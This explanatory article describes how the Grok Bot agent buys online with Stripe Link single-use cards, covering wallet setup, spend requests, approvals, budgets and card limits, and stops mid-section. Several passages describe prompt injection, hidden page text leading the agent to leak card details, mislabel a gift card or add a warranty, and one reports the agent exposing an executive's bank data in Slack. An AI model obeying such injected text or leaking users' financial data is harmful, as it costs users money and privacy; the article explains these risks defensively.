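# How Grok Bot Pays with Stripe Link's Single-Use Cards

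## Grok Bot, Stripe Link and the August 2026 launch

Grok Bot is an AI agent from SpaceXSI, the artificial intelligence unit of Elon Musk's SpaceX. AI agents use language models to carry out tasks, such as clicking through websites or filling in forms, rather than only answer questions as a chatbot does. Since 28 August 2026, Grok Bot has been able to buy from online shops with single-use cards from Link, a digital wallet owned by the payments company Stripe. Each card is a virtual card number that works for one purchase, and Link issues it after the user approves the charge.

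Stripe documents Link in detail, but the documentation is written for all agents that connect to Link. SpaceXSI has published much less about how Grok Bot uses the wallet. Most public information about Grok Bot's purchases therefore describes Link in general, and it applies to Grok Bot only to the extent that SpaceXSI has kept to Link's standard setup.

### Grok Bot

SpaceXSI's *Release Notes* date Grok Bot to 11 August 2026. Each user has a set of "Bots", persistent agents with their own names and roles, and gives them work by sending messages. The Bots work on a cloud computer, which SpaceXSI's *Grok Bot* describes as a virtual machine with a browser, a file system and a terminal. The browser is the important part for shopping, because only some services offer a direct software connection that a Bot can use. Elsewhere, the Bot uses the web page itself, clicking and typing as a person would.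 The cloud computer keeps running when the user closes their laptop, so a Bot can continue until it finishes or needs an approval.

All of a user's Bots share this one computer. Each has its own screen, so several can work at once, but they share files, browser sessions and logins. SpaceXSI's *Frequently asked questions*, last updated on 12 November 2026, advises against relying on separate Bots as a security boundary.

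Users cannot choose the language model behind a Bot. Grok Bot picks one for each task, either SpaceXSI's own or one from an outside provider, and does not show which. The model that reads a shop's page and fills in the order may therefore not be a Grok model. Grok Bot is a separate app from Grok, the company's chatbot. Users sign in to Grok Bot with an account for Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceXSI sells on the same subscription.

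The company has changed its name twice since the summer, and older pages use the older names. SpaceX bought it in February 2026 as xAI. It became SpaceXAI on 6 July (Gizmodo, 2026) and still had that name at the time of the Link launch. On 4 October, Musk posted that the name would change again, to SpaceXSI, because President Trump wanted people to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Reuters, *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI*, 2026). The company has since adopted the new name. Its list of announcements, with SpaceXSI's *Grok Voice 3.0* (2026) at the top, now uses it even in an entry from May.

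### Link and its wallet for agents

Stripe's main business is processing payments for online sellers. Its Link service lets shoppers save their cards, bank accounts and addresses once, then check out without typing them again at more than a million businesses, by Link's own count. Konrad (2026), in *Data*, put the number of users at 300 million in October.

In April 2026 Stripe opened its Link wallet to AI agents through a feature first called "Link's wallet for agents" and now called Link Agent Wallet. An agent with the user's authorisation can send Link a spend request for a stated amount on one purchase. If the user approves, Link gives the agent a single-use card or, where the seller supports it, a Shared Payment Token, a Stripe credential that lets the seller charge the user without receiving a card number. The money comes from the user's own card or bank account. Hill, the Stripe manager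 in charge of Link, writes in the launch post, *Giving agents the ability to pay*, that the agent never gets the details of that card or account.

Grok Bot is one of many agents on this system. Konrad counted about 200 in October, and Link's *Give your agent a wallet you control* lists Grok Bot alongside Meta's assistant Muse and several smaller products.

### The launch and who can use it now

Two posts announced the Link feature on 28 August 2026, seventeen days after Grok Bot's release. According to the posts, the user connects Link, asks a Bot to shop and approves every spend request, and Link supplies a new single-use card for each payment. Users in the United States would get the feature first, and it would reach mobile later. SpaceXSI's list of announcements has Grok Bot entries for 26 and 29 August but none for the Link feature. The feature is separate from PayBox, a payment tool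 from the crypto company MoonPay that arrived in the Grok chatbot three days later, as Grigera Naón reported in *X's AI tool Grok now allows users to buy or lend crypto* (2026).

Few people could have used Grok Bot in its first two weeks. It began as a beta for subscribers to SuperGrok Heavy, Cursor Ultra and Cursor Teams Premium, according to eWeek's *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot Runs Workplace Tasks on Its Own Cloud Computer* (2026). SpaceXSI added the cheaper SuperGrok and Cursor Pro plans, and the rest of Cursor Teams, on 26 August, two days before the Link launch. Enterprise customers followed on 3 September. On 12 October the company introduced The X Subscription, a single plan for Grok, Grok Bot, Cursor and X Premium, and new customers now start there. By mid-November these accounts had access:

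| Account | Who gets Grok Bot |
| --- | --- |
| The X Subscription | Premium, Super and Ultra, but not Free or Plus |
| Older Cursor plans | Pro, Pro+, Ultra and self-serve Teams |
| Grok or X subscription that the user links to an older Cursor account | SuperGrok, SuperGrok Plus, SuperGrok Heavy and X Premium+, but not SuperGrok Lite |
| Self-serve Grok Business | Anyone with an assigned seat |
| Cursor Enterprise | Members of a team whose administrator has switched it on |

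Some accounts without a paid plan can also start a trial. The subscription covers the Bot's work, which draws on a weekly usage allowance. The user pays separately, through Link, for anything the Bot buys.

Grok Bot runs on macOS, Windows and Linux, and has companion apps for iPhone and Android. It is unclear whether Link purchases are available in the phone apps, because SpaceXSI lists the apps in its November FAQ but does not mention Stripe's wallet there.

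Link's agent payments have expanded beyond the United States, but the sources differ on how far. Stripe's *Link Agent Wallet* gives their availability as "US and Canadian customers", while Link's own FAQ also lists Mexico, Japan and Singapore. Canada is on both lists, so its inclusion is fairly certain, but only the FAQ includes the other three. Even in a supported country, Link may reject a particular card, since eligibility can depend on the card's brand, its currency, its issuer's country and the agent in use.

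Both lists cover Link as a whole. The launch posts mentioned only the United States, and neither Stripe's page nor Link's FAQ lists any other country for Grok Bot's connection to Link. So a Canadian can have a Link wallet that works with agents but not know whether it works with Grok Bot.

Link determines eligibility by the country where a person first created their Link account, even if they later move. Someone who opened an account in an unsupported country and has since moved to a supported one needs a new account, with a phone number, address and payment method that match the new country. Stripe does not apply this country restriction to sellers.

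### How an online card payment works

When a shopper pays by card, the shop first gets a promise of money and receives the money later, though to the shopper it looks like an immediate transfer.

The *cardholder* is the person paying. The *issuer* is the bank or other company that provided the card and keeps the account behind it. The *merchant* is the shop. The *card network*, such as Visa or Mastercard, carries messages between issuers and the merchants' banks and sets the rules for everyone.

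Suppose someone buys a $40 kettle and types their card number, expiry date and security code into the checkout form. The merchant's payment company sends these details and the amount through the network to the issuer. The issuer checks that the card is valid, the account has enough money or credit, and the charge does not look like fraud. It usually responds within seconds. In an *authorization*, the issuer allows the charge and reserves $40 in the account. The cardholder sees a pending amount, but the merchant has not received any money yet.

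Next the merchant claims the money, which is called *capture*. Many shops do this immediately, while others wait until they have confirmed or shipped the order. When an agent buys through Link, the merchant has up to seven days to capture the payment. If it doesn't, the authorization expires and the user pays nothing. *Settlement* follows capture. The issuer pays the merchant's bank through the card network, and the merchant receives the money minus fees. This commonly takes a day or more.

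None of these steps requires a physical card. The issuer uses the card number to find the right account, and it can create several numbers for the same account. A *virtual card number* is one of these extra numbers, with its own expiry date and security code. A checkout form accepts it like any other card number. Its advantage is that the issuer can set rules for that number alone, such as a maximum amount or a single permitted use, and can cancel it while the main card keeps working.

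Link's single-use cards are virtual card numbers, with Link acting as an intermediary between the merchant and the user's bank. Each purchase involves two payments: the merchant charges the single-use card, and Link collects the money from the user's underlying payment method. The charge may therefore appear on the user's statement with "LINK*" before the merchant's name, and a refund may have to pass through Link.

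### Why an agent needs a card of its own

Several companies have designed protocols that let one program pay another directly. But as Hill acknowledged in April, these are still gaining adoption, and for now agents have to use the payment methods that sellers already accept. At most shops that means a checkout form made for people. Grok Bot can fill in such a form with its browser, but it needs a card number to enter.

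Paying with the user's own card number would work, but it would be a bad choice. Anyone with the number, expiry date and security code can try to charge the account repeatedly at many online shops until the issuer blocks the card or its owner notices. A person who shares these details to buy a $40 kettle exposes the whole balance or credit limit. The agent might accidentally order twice after misreading a confirmation page, or enter the number at a fake shop. An attacker can also use prompt injection, hiding text in a web page that the agent mistakes for an instruction, to make it send the card details elsewhere.

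A permanent card number is even riskier with Grok Bot because all the Bots on an account share a computer. If one Bot leaves the number in a file there, every other Bot can read it, including one that opens email from strangers. The day after Grok Bot's release, eWeek raised the broader concern that an agent that signs in to a system may inherit access to everything the account can reach, so buyers need to know which actions require approval and how to revoke that access.

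A single-use card reduces the losses from the same accidents. The number stops working after the purchase, and someone who gets it beforehand could spend at most the amount the user approved for that purchase. The user also doesn't have to replace their main card and update every subscription that uses it. But the card doesn't prevent mistaken purchases, so one with a $40 limit can still be used to buy the wrong $40 kettle.

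Once the user has connected Link, they can tell a Bot what to buy. The Bot finds the item, takes it to the checkout and sends Link a spend request with a maximum amount. The user approves the request on Link's website or in its app, with Face ID, Touch ID or a passkey (a login key that the user's device unlocks). While it waits, the Bot keeps checking for an answer, as Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* requires of every agent on Link. After the approval, Link reserves the money on the underlying payment method and releases the single-use card, and the Bot enters the card number in the merchant's form.

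## Connecting Link and choosing how the Bot pays

A Bot can pay with Link only after the user connects the wallet to Grok Bot. It can also pay with the user's own card, either saved or entered for one purchase, or with two other wallets, X Money and Shop Pay. A Bot needs the user's approval for every Link payment but can use a saved card without asking.

### Connecting the wallet

Vault, Grok Bot's store for saved logins, payment cards and contact details, has a Payments tab for connecting a wallet (Copes, 2026, *A deep dive into Grok Bot*). Vault is in both the phone and desktop apps, which makes it more likely that Link purchases work on phones. Users can also start with a purchase, since Link's instructions for Grok Bot begin with downloading the app and telling the agent to buy something. Link lists Grok Bot separately from agents such as OpenClaw, which reach the wallet through a command-line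 program.

Users normally connect the wallet only once. *Agentic Payments*, Vellum's guide to another assistant that pays through Link, describes a single connection followed by a spend request for each purchase.

Grok Bot connects to outside apps through OAuth, a standard that lets people give one service limited access to their account at another without sharing their password. SpaceXSI's *Use the computer and apps*, last updated on 12 November 2026, lists Shop Pay among these apps, and Link very probably connects in the same way. Grok Bot opens the other company's sign-in page in the user's browser, where the user signs in and agrees to the access. The company then issues a token, a string of characters that represents the permission. Grok Bot includes the token in later requests, and the company uses it to identify the account and check what the user has allowed. The user can withdraw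 the permission without changing their password, because Grok Bot never receives the password.

The user has about ten minutes to finish signing in before having to start again. An app can appear as added before the user has signed in, but it shows "Needs auth" or "Disconnected".

Cursor's servers keep the token and don't give it to the Bots, so a Bot compromised by a prompt injection can't send it to an attacker. But that Bot can still use the connection, and so can every other Bot on the account. If Link works like the other apps, a Bot set up to sort email could send Link a spend request for a pair of shoes. Link would ask the user to approve the request, and the user would have to notice that something was wrong with it.

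A connection to Link can cover more than shopping. Through Link Agent Wallet, Stripe lets agents request data from the bank accounts that a customer has connected to Link. Link also invites users to share their purchase history so that agents can recommend brands. An agent needs neither to make a purchase, so users may want to check what Link asks them to agree to.

Copes reports that, according to the 26 October changelog, Link's one-time cards work in the United States and Canada, so Canadians can apparently now use Link with Grok Bot. The other countries in Link's FAQ seem to be excluded.

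### Choosing the default payment method

Two settings determine where the money comes from, one in Grok Bot and one in Link.

Grok Bot users choose which payment method the Bots try first. Copes describes selecting Shop Pay under "Pay with" or making it the default. If someone connects Link but leaves a saved card as the first choice, the Bot may pay with the saved card.

Link has its own default among the cards and bank accounts in the wallet, and changing the default in Grok Bot doesn't change it. An agent can name the card or account to charge in a spend request. If it doesn't, Link charges the customer's default or the first eligible method, according to Stripe. Someone with both a personal credit card and a joint bank account in the wallet should therefore check Link's default before the first purchase.

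### Paying without Link

A card saved in Vault is the most convenient option and gives Bots the most freedom. The user enters it once, and a Bot can then fill it in at checkout "without a separate approval each time", according to SpaceXSI's *Approvals, security, and privacy*, last updated on 23 November 2026. In chats in the Grok Bot app, the Bot can see the card's number and security code so that it can type them into the shop's form. Saved passwords are better protected, because Grok Bot fills them in without showing them to the model.

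Copes writes that a Bot never sees saved card numbers or security codes, but SpaceXSI's own page is a more reliable source. If the Bot runs on an outside provider's model, the card number may also pass through that provider's systems. Users can't restrict a saved card to one Bot. Each Vault item has a field for hints, such as "Use for work purchases", which help a Bot choose a card but don't stop it from using another.

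A Secure Form lets the user pay with their own card without saving it. The Bot shows the form in the chat, the user enters the card details, and Grok Bot puts them straight into the shop's page without showing them to the model. The user has to enter the card again for the next purchase, so the Bot can't reuse it on its own. The shop still receives the real card number and could charge it again or expose it in a data breach.

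The form also has a checkbox labelled "Securely save to Bot's vault". If the user ticks it, the card becomes a Vault card, and the next purchase may go through without the user's involvement. The password manager 1Password can supply logins to Grok Bot but doesn't fill in payment cards.

Shop Pay is the wallet of Shopify, whose software runs many online stores. SpaceXSI describes it as a way for the Bot to check out on Shopify stores. Copes adds that the Bot uses a one-time Shop card when a store doesn't support Shop checkout. That would make Shop Pay the closest alternative to Link.

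X Money is the payment service of Musk's social network, X. Copes notes that linking an X account to Grok Bot also connects X Money. Someone who links X to have a Bot organise their bookmarks may therefore add a payment method by accident, so it helps to check the Payments tab afterwards.

| Route | Who sees the card number | Does the user approve each payment? | Where it works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
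| Link | The Bot and the shop see a single-use number; the user's own card number stays in Link | Yes | Online card checkouts, for users in the United States and Canada |
| Card saved in Vault | The shop sees the user's real number, and so can the Bot in app chats | Not separately | Online card checkouts |
| Card entered in a Secure Form and not saved | The shop sees the real number, but the Bot doesn't | In effect, because the user enters the card each time | Online card checkouts |
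| Shop Pay | Unclear at Shop checkout; elsewhere the Bot uses a one-time Shop card | Yes, according to the October changelog | Shopify stores, and others through the one-time card |
| X Money | Unclear | Yes, according to the October changelog | Unclear; the user needs an X account |

### Does a saved card need approval?

SpaceXSI has given different answers about whether users must approve purchases made with a saved card. Users still approve every purchase, according to the 26 October changelog cited by Copes. A demonstration video from 2 November shows the same promise on the Vault screen: "Grok Bot pays with this first. You still approve every purchase." But according to SpaceXSI's approvals page, updated three weeks later, the Bot needs no separate approval for a saved card.

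The November page is the safer guide because it is the most recent of the three and advises people who want to approve every payment not to save a card. That advice would be pointless if Grok Bot always asked for approval, even with a saved card.

Auto Review, a model-based check that is on by default, may explain part of the disagreement. It decides whether an action runs or waits for the user, and it may well stop some purchases with a saved card to ask about them. But it lets most actions run without asking, so a user can't count on it to stop every payment.

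SpaceXSI used to involve the user more in payments. In an earlier, undated version of *Approvals, security, and privacy*, which doesn't mention Vault, the Bot was supposed to hand over the computer to the user for "payment confirmations". In the current version, the Bot still hands it over for bank card verification, an extra check that card issuers sometimes require. The issuer decides when to run this check, so many purchases will go through without it.

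Both versions also advise users to keep purchasing "behind approval". With a saved card, users have to arrange that themselves.

### Musk's advice to photograph a card

Around 10 October 2026, Musk suggested an even quicker way to pay. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Gives Financial Advice* (2026) reported that he told people on X to "just take a picture of your credit card" and send it to the Bot, which would then shop for them.

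Musk tried the shopping feature himself by asking for Star Wars Lego sets suitable for young children, according to The Yeshiva World's *AI DEMO BACKFIRES*. After the order went through, he shared a screenshot with his more than 240 million followers. It showed two Texas addresses, order details and some card information, according to Ginzburg's Hebrew-language article *Musk asked Grok to order him Lego, and exposed his personal details* (2026). *Brain Genius Elon Musk Posts Private Info To X App* (Marquis, 2026) identifies the card information as the last four digits and also mentions an email address.

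The replies to Musk included privacy warnings and many jokes, and critics pointed out that the security safeguards were unclear. Marquis's article was blunter: "Please don't let the AI shop for you."

The screenshot and the advice are separate problems. Musk published the screenshot himself, so it isn't evidence that Grok Bot leaked anything. Nobody can pay with only the last four digits of a card. A photograph of a card is more dangerous because it can show all the card details needed at checkout.

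Musk's suggestion also conflicts with his company's documentation. The current approvals page has a section headed "Keep passwords and payment details out of the chat", and SpaceXSI provides Vault and Secure Forms for entering cards. In app chats, the Bot can see the number of a Vault card just as it can see one in a photo, but the user can remove the card from Vault in the settings. A photo becomes part of a conversation, which Grok Bot stores outside the cloud computer, so deleting the files on that computer doesn't delete the photo.

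Neither the approvals page nor SpaceXSI's page about the computer explains what happens to such a photo. Grok Bot might delete the image after reading the number, or it might save the card to Vault, where later purchases need no separate approval. It might also copy the image to the shared computer. Users can opt out of model training through their Cursor account settings, but SpaceXSI doesn't explain whether it filters card photos out of the training data it collects from users who haven't opted out.

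In an incident reported a few days before Musk's posts, Grok Bot exposed the bank balances and spending of a chief executive, Shane Mac, in his company's Slack, the workplace chat service. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, attributed the leak to agents sharing one cloud computer. No payment card was involved, but a card number copied into a shared file could spread the same way. Since 11 October, Grok Bot has asked before sharing bank or brokerage data elsewhere, according to the changelog that Copes cites. Copes's description of the change doesn't mention card numbers.

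### Settings for approving every payment

A user who wants to approve each payment can set up Grok Bot as follows:

1. In Settings → Vault, remove any saved payment card.
2. Connect Link in the Payments tab and make it the default payment method.
3. If a Secure Form asks for a card, leave "Securely save to Bot's vault" unchecked.
4. In Settings → General, under Bot, keep Auto-review on and open Custom rules.
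5. Under "When Grok Bot wants to", enter something like "pay for anything or place an order". Choose "Ask first" and press Add Rule.

Removing the saved card is the most important step, and it is the one SpaceXSI recommends for this purpose. The "Ask first" rule is a backup, because a model has to recognise that an action matches it. When the model does, Grok Bot always stops, even if another rule allows the action. SpaceXSI warns that Auto Review should complement explicit limits on what a Bot may do, not replace them. Turning Auto Review off also disables the user's rules.

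When Grok Bot shows an approval card for a purchase, the user should choose "Allow once", because "Always allow" saves a rule that lets similar actions run on their own. Link offers a similar choice for agents in general, where users can approve the amount of each purchase or approve a budget and leave the individual purchases to the agent. The launch posts say Grok Bot asks every time, but a user who sees the budget option should decline it.

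If a shop already has the user's card on file and a Bot is signed in to the user's account there, the Bot may be able to place an order without Link, Vault or a Secure Form. These sign-ins usually last from one task to the next. Of the five steps above, only the "Ask first" rule could stop such an order, so it is safer to delete the card from the shop's account or sign out of the shop on the Bot's computer.

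## Reviewing and approving a charge

The user has to approve or deny each spend request within minutes, largely from a description the Bot wrote. Grok Bot may also show an approval card in the chat, which controls what the Bot does rather than what it spends.

### What a spend request contains

Stripe illustrates the format with a pair of running shoes that cost $120.00 plus $11.00 for shipping, which makes a request for $131.00. To get a single-use card, the agent fills in these fields:

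| Field | Required? | In the running-shoes example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amount | Yes | $131.00 |
| Currency | No, US dollars by default | Left out, so US dollars |
| Merchant name | Yes | "Example Store" |
| Merchant web address | Yes | The page for the shoes |
| Line items (the things in the order) | No | One pair of trail running shoes at $120.00 |
| Totals | No | Subtotal $120.00, shipping $11.00, total $131.00 |
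| Explanation | Yes, at least 100 characters | Where the shoes come from and how the customer chose them |
| Payment method | No | Left out, so Link chooses |

The amount is a firm limit. In Stripe's talk *What Stripe data tells us about the AI consumer*, the day after the wallet launched, Hill used the example of an $84.98 flower order and explained that Link would decline any charge above that amount.

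The agent writes the amount in the currency's smallest unit, so the $131 running-shoes request contains the number 13100. A Bot that got the unit wrong could ask for $1.31 or $13,100. Asking for $13,100 would be the dangerous mistake, but it is easy to spot on the approval screen.

Line items and totals are optional. An item needs only a name, though the agent can add a quantity, unit price, description, picture and link. Totals can list tax, shipping, fees, tips and discounts separately. If the agent leaves all this out, the user has to judge the purchase from the amount, the shop and the explanation.

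The "total" line and the amount are separate fields, and Stripe doesn't explain whether Link rejects a request if they differ. The user should therefore rely on the amount Link asks them to approve, not the itemised list.

Stripe's example also has no tax line. A 6% sales tax on the shoes would add $7.20 and bring the order to $138.20. The Bot couldn't pay that with an approval for $131.00 and would have to ask the user to approve a higher amount.

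### The Bot writes the description

Stripe tells developers that the explanation should name the item, the seller and the reason for the purchase. The explanation for the running shoes is 135 characters long and states that the customer picked them after comparing three options with the shopping assistant.

The minimum length stops an agent from writing only "shoes", but it doesn't ensure that the explanation is true. Link took no part in the conversation, so it can't check whether the customer compared anything, but the customer can. If the explanation describes a choice the customer never made, that is a good reason to deny the request.

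When the Bot pays with a single-use card, it also supplies the shop's name and web address. Link itself identifies the seller only for payments made with a Shared Payment Token or a Link Pay Token, which an agent enters in place of card details at some Stripe checkouts. If the Bot lands on a fake shop, it could therefore copy that shop's details into a request that looks ordinary. A prompt injection could also make the Bot describe a gift card as running shoes.

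In its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2026), Stripe warns that agents may misinterpret instructions or give inaccurate information about products and prices. Agents may also put wrong information into the user's Link transaction history, so the history isn't fully independent evidence of what the Bot bought.

Link treats the user's approval as covering only the proposed amount, though the screen may suggest that it covers more. Those terms, which took effect on 20 October, define a spend request as the amount of money that the agent presents for approval. If the user approves $131.00 for shoes in size 9 and the Bot orders size 6, Link still holds the user responsible for the purchase.

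### What to check before approving

The Bot's chat messages are a poor check on its spend request, because a Bot that misread the shop's page would probably repeat the mistake in both. The checkout page is a better source. The user can open the Bot's computer from Grok Bot and look at the order there, comparing these details:

- The web address in the browser should belong to the shop the user had in mind, and the request should name the same shop.
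- The cart should contain the right model, size, colour and quantity. A request without line items may mention none of these.
- The final total should match the request, including tax, shipping and any tip, and be in the expected currency. The price on the product page is often lower.
- The order should be a single purchase if that is what the user wants. Stripe's request format has no field for repeat charges, so a subscription may look like any other payment.
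- The delivery address should be correct. The request format has no field for this either. An agent can read the addresses saved in Link, and Stripe advises it to use the default unless the customer picks another, so gifts and recent moves need particular care.

The user should also check which card or account will be charged and which agent is asking, since one person can connect several agents to Link. In the talk, Hill demonstrated the approval process with an agent that posts letters. A notification for $3.40 arrived on Hill's phone, and the Link app showed the amount, the merchant and the agent's explanation. Hill then chose an airline credit card and approved the payment with Face ID.

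Users may gain nothing by choosing a card for its points. According to Stripe's terms, they don't receive their own card's rewards when Link creates a separate payment method for the purchase, as it does with a single-use card.

Link gives the agent a web address for the approval page, which the agent can pass on to the user. A user who doubts a link in the chat can open the Link app instead and look for the request there. If anything else seems wrong, the user can deny the request without being charged, and the Bot can send a corrected one.

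### From pending to approved, denied or expired

A spend request is pending until the user answers. It can then move to several other states:

| State | Meaning | What Stripe tells the agent to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pending | Link is waiting for the user | Keep checking |
| Approved | The single-use card is available | Collect the card and pay |
| Denied | The user refused | Tell the user, and don't try again without a new request |
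| Expired | The user didn't answer in time, or the agent didn't use the card in time | Create a new request if the user still wants the item |
| Canceled | Someone or something stopped the request before completion | Create a new request if the user still wants the item |
| Requires action | The account or payment method needs attention | Follow the instructions that Link returns |

After approval, the request becomes "submitted" while the payment is in progress, and then "succeeded" or "failed".

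Stripe gives the user 30 minutes to respond. Link's FAQ lists 30 minutes in one answer but ten in another. The shorter figure may be out of date or may describe how long agents usually wait. An agent can also set its own expiry time. Answering within ten minutes is safest.

Stripe's command-line tool also stops checking for approval after ten minutes by default. Developers can change this limit, but the command in Stripe's guide would still stop at about ten minutes because it checks every two seconds, up to 300 times. The user can therefore approve a request after the agent has stopped waiting.

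Suppose an agent with the default setting asks for $131.00 at 3:00 pm. It stops checking for approval at 3:10, but the request stays open, and the user approves it at 3:20. Link reserves $131.00 on the user's card and makes the single-use card available, but the agent doesn't collect it, so the shoes stay in the cart.

The user can fix this by telling the agent to check the same request again. The approval is still valid, and in Stripe's sample data the single-use card works until twelve hours after the agent created the request. If the agent never returns, the request expires and the shop gets no payment. If the user had not answered by 3:30, the request would have expired without any charge.

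The bigger danger is that the user sees no confirmation from the shop, asks the agent to start again and ends up with two pairs of shoes. Link advises people to check their Link Activity and the shop's order history before trying again. If there is no order, or the first request is still active, they should contact Link Support before approving another request for the same purchase. An active request may also prevent the agent from creating a new one.

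Grok Bot may not have this gap, because it apparently doesn't use the command-line tool. Stripe also offers code libraries for hosted services, whose developers decide how long to wait. SpaceXSI's guidance on approvals doesn't give a waiting time for Link, so users may not have the full 30 minutes.

### Grok Bot's own approval card

Link controls only whether the Bot gets the money. Auto Review, Grok Bot's model-based check, covers the Bot's other actions, such as signing in to a shop, accepting its terms or pressing the order button.

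Auto Review covers commands, connected apps and use of the computer, and it can also refuse an action outright, according to Cursor's *Grok Bot for Teams and Enterprise*. SpaceXSI adds that Auto Review considers what the user asked for in their own messages, not text from an email or web page. If a shop's page contained hidden text telling the Bot to add a $90 warranty, Auto Review shouldn't treat that as the user's request, although a model can still make a mistake.

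A purchase the user clearly requested may go ahead without an approval card. If someone writes "buy these shoes for up to $140", Auto Review might treat the request as approval. An "Ask first" rule for purchases is meant to produce an approval card even then. In companies, administrators can also add an instruction that blocks payments for every member.

An approval card shows the proposed action and its inputs, sometimes with a warning such as "This can't be undone". If the card comes from an "Ask first" rule, it has "Allow" and "Not now" buttons and an option to edit the rule.

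Any new message in a chat closes its open approval cards. A user who writes "does that include shipping?" before pressing a button will see the card marked as expired and have to ask the Bot to try again. Changing the Auto Review settings also closes open cards.

The two approvals differ as follows:

| | Link's spend request | Grok Bot's approval card |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the user allows | Spending up to a stated amount | One action by the Bot |
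| When it appears | For every purchase, unless the user has approved a budget | When Auto Review or an "Ask first" rule stops an action |
| How the user approves | Passkey, Face ID or Touch ID | A button in the chat |
| Time to answer | 30 minutes, or possibly ten | No time limit for work that began in the chat; 30 minutes for background work |
| After a refusal | The Bot needs a new spend request | After "Deny", the Bot doesn't try or ask again until the user sends another message |

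### Does one tap serve both?

Pressing "Allow once" on an approval card probably isn't enough to release a single-use card. Link wants to make sure that a person is approving a spend request, so it doesn't accept even a password. SpaceXSI doesn't describe any check that a person is pressing the approval card's buttons.

Grok Bot seems to have a separate display for these cards. Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Bot Desktop Stable* (2026), a third-party record of the app's releases, lists "virtual-card flows" among the additions in version 0.30.0, with outcomes including "approved", "denied" and "needs auth". The entry is dated early on 29 August UTC, which was still the evening of the Link launch in the United States, so it very likely refers to Link's cards.

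Most likely, the chat shows that the Bot has asked for a card, the user approves the request with Link, and the chat then displays the result. "Needs auth" could mean that the user has to sign in to Link first. But a short list of outcomes doesn't show what is on each screen, and SpaceXSI's guidance on approvals doesn't mention Link.

Stripe also lets some partners put the approval inside their own app. Users of Meta's Muse approve the total in the chat, according to Stripe's announcement of the Muse integration. Grok Bot could have a similar arrangement. With that arrangement, the user would still be approving the amount, and Auto Review could still stop the Bot before it placed the order.

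A user with a broad "Ask first" rule could see three prompts for one purchase. Grok Bot might show one before it sends the spend request, Link would show one to approve the payment, and Grok Bot might show another before it presses the order button. The last prompt is easy to overlook because the user has already approved the payment. Until they answer it, Link has reserved the money but the shop hasn't received the order.

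On a Team Bot, which colleagues share, the prompts could go to different people. Each person answers the approval cards for their own tasks, but apps the Bot's owner connects work in everyone's chats. If that includes Link, a colleague could allow an action while the spend request goes to the owner's phone. Stripe's terms restrict Link's agent connections to personal use unless Stripe agrees otherwise, so it is better not to connect a wallet to a shared Bot.

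### Approving a budget instead of each purchase

When the wallet launched in April 2026, every spend request required the user's review. Hill wrote that Stripe planned to let people set spending limits and choose when an agent could act without further approval. The budget option on Link's site is a version of this.

Stripe's other documents only partly reflect the change. Link's FAQ still requires biometric approval for every purchase, and the developer guide has no budget field, since each spend request covers one purchase. The looser October terms require users to review each request "to the extent required", which could allow purchases without individual review.

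There is no good evidence that Grok Bot supports budgets. Link's page advertising budgets names Grok Bot but doesn't specify which agents offer them. Grok Bot users will probably get a separate request each time, as the launch posts and the October changelog describe.

If budgets reach Grok Bot, the main benefit will be fewer interruptions. A user could approve a $200 grocery budget once instead of approving four $50 orders separately. Budgets would also help with routines, the tasks that a Bot runs on a schedule. If a routine tries to buy something at 3 am, the spend request and any approval card expire after 30 minutes, probably while the user is asleep. With a budget, the order could go through unless Auto Review stopped it.

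In return, the user gives up the chance to check each shop and price before the Bot pays. One bad order could use up the rest of the budget, so an early mistake could cost $200 rather than $50. An attacker who had misled the Bot would no longer need the user to approve a false description. The user might notice the charge only later, in Link's transaction history.

A budget could also complicate refunds. Link's *Help with Link agent wallet purchases* says a charge may qualify for a refund if the user didn't approve the spend request with biometrics. It doesn't explain what happens if the user approved a budget with biometrics but never saw the individual request.

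Even so, a budget would be safer than a card saved in Vault, because Link doesn't cap spending on that card. A user could also combine a Link budget with an "Ask first" rule for purchases in Grok Bot. Link would then limit the total, and the user could still stop individual orders in the chat, as long as Auto Review recognised them as purchases.

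## How the single-use card works and what it limits

Link sets the limits on the card it issues after approval, so they should apply to Grok Bot as they do to other agents. SpaceXSI determines how safely a Bot handles the card number, but it hasn't described that part of its integration.

### What the Bot receives

The Bot gets a card number, security code, expiry date and billing address to enter in the shop's payment form. Link leaves these details out of its ordinary responses about a spend request, so an agent has to ask for them specifically. The example in Stripe's developer guide is a Visa card with a name and a San Francisco address, while Vellum's assistant may get a Visa or a Mastercard.

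The shop doesn't need to support Link or use Stripe. According to Stripe's *Link CLI*, the guide to its command-line tool, the card "works anywhere". But some shops block automated buyers, and Link may restrict certain kinds of goods.

The example card's expiry date, which goes into the shop's form, is June 2029, but the card stops working within twelve hours. A shop that saves the card would have no sign of this earlier cutoff.

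### Where the money comes from

For a $131.00 shoe order, the payment goes through these steps:

1. The user approves the request, and Link authorises $131.00 on the underlying payment method. A pending amount can appear before the shop has asked for anything.
2. The Bot submits the shop's form, and the shop requests authorization on the single-use card.
3. Stripe, whose card-issuing service Link is built on, checks the request. Stripe's *Issuing authorizations* lists three checks: whether the balance behind the card has enough money, whether the card is active and whether its spending rules allow the charge.
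4. Link authorises the final cost on the underlying payment method. This may be less than $131.00 if tax or shipping turned out lower.
5. The shop captures the payment, and the user pays Link.

Link's FAQ doesn't explain whether the authorization in step 4 replaces the one in step 1. If the user's bank is slow to release the first, both could be pending for a while and tie up $262.00. That would matter most to someone paying by debit card from an account with little money in it.

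Under Stripe's October terms, the user's payment to Link also settles what they owe the shop. The statement label is "LNKAGNT*" and the shop's name in the terms, but "LINK*" in the FAQ, so users should look for both.

### Which limits does Link enforce?

In the launch post, Hill wrote that the card "can be scoped" by amount, currency and merchant. That describes the available controls, but it doesn't show that Link applies all of them to every card. The evidence is better for some limits than for others:

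| Limit | Does Link enforce it? | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One successful use | Yes | Some shops can submit a charge without authorization |
| Approved amount | Yes, at authorization | The final charge can be higher |
| Currency | Not shown | Stripe may convert a foreign charge instead of refusing it |
| Merchant | Not shown | Another shop may be able to charge the card |
| Period of validity | Yes | The shop can still capture an earlier authorization |

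#### One successful use

Stripe tells developers that a virtual card "can't be used twice". According to Stripe's *Issuing lifecycle controls*, a company using Stripe's card-issuing service can set this up by limiting the card to one payment. Stripe then cancels the card after the first approved authorization above $1. Declined attempts don't count toward the limit.

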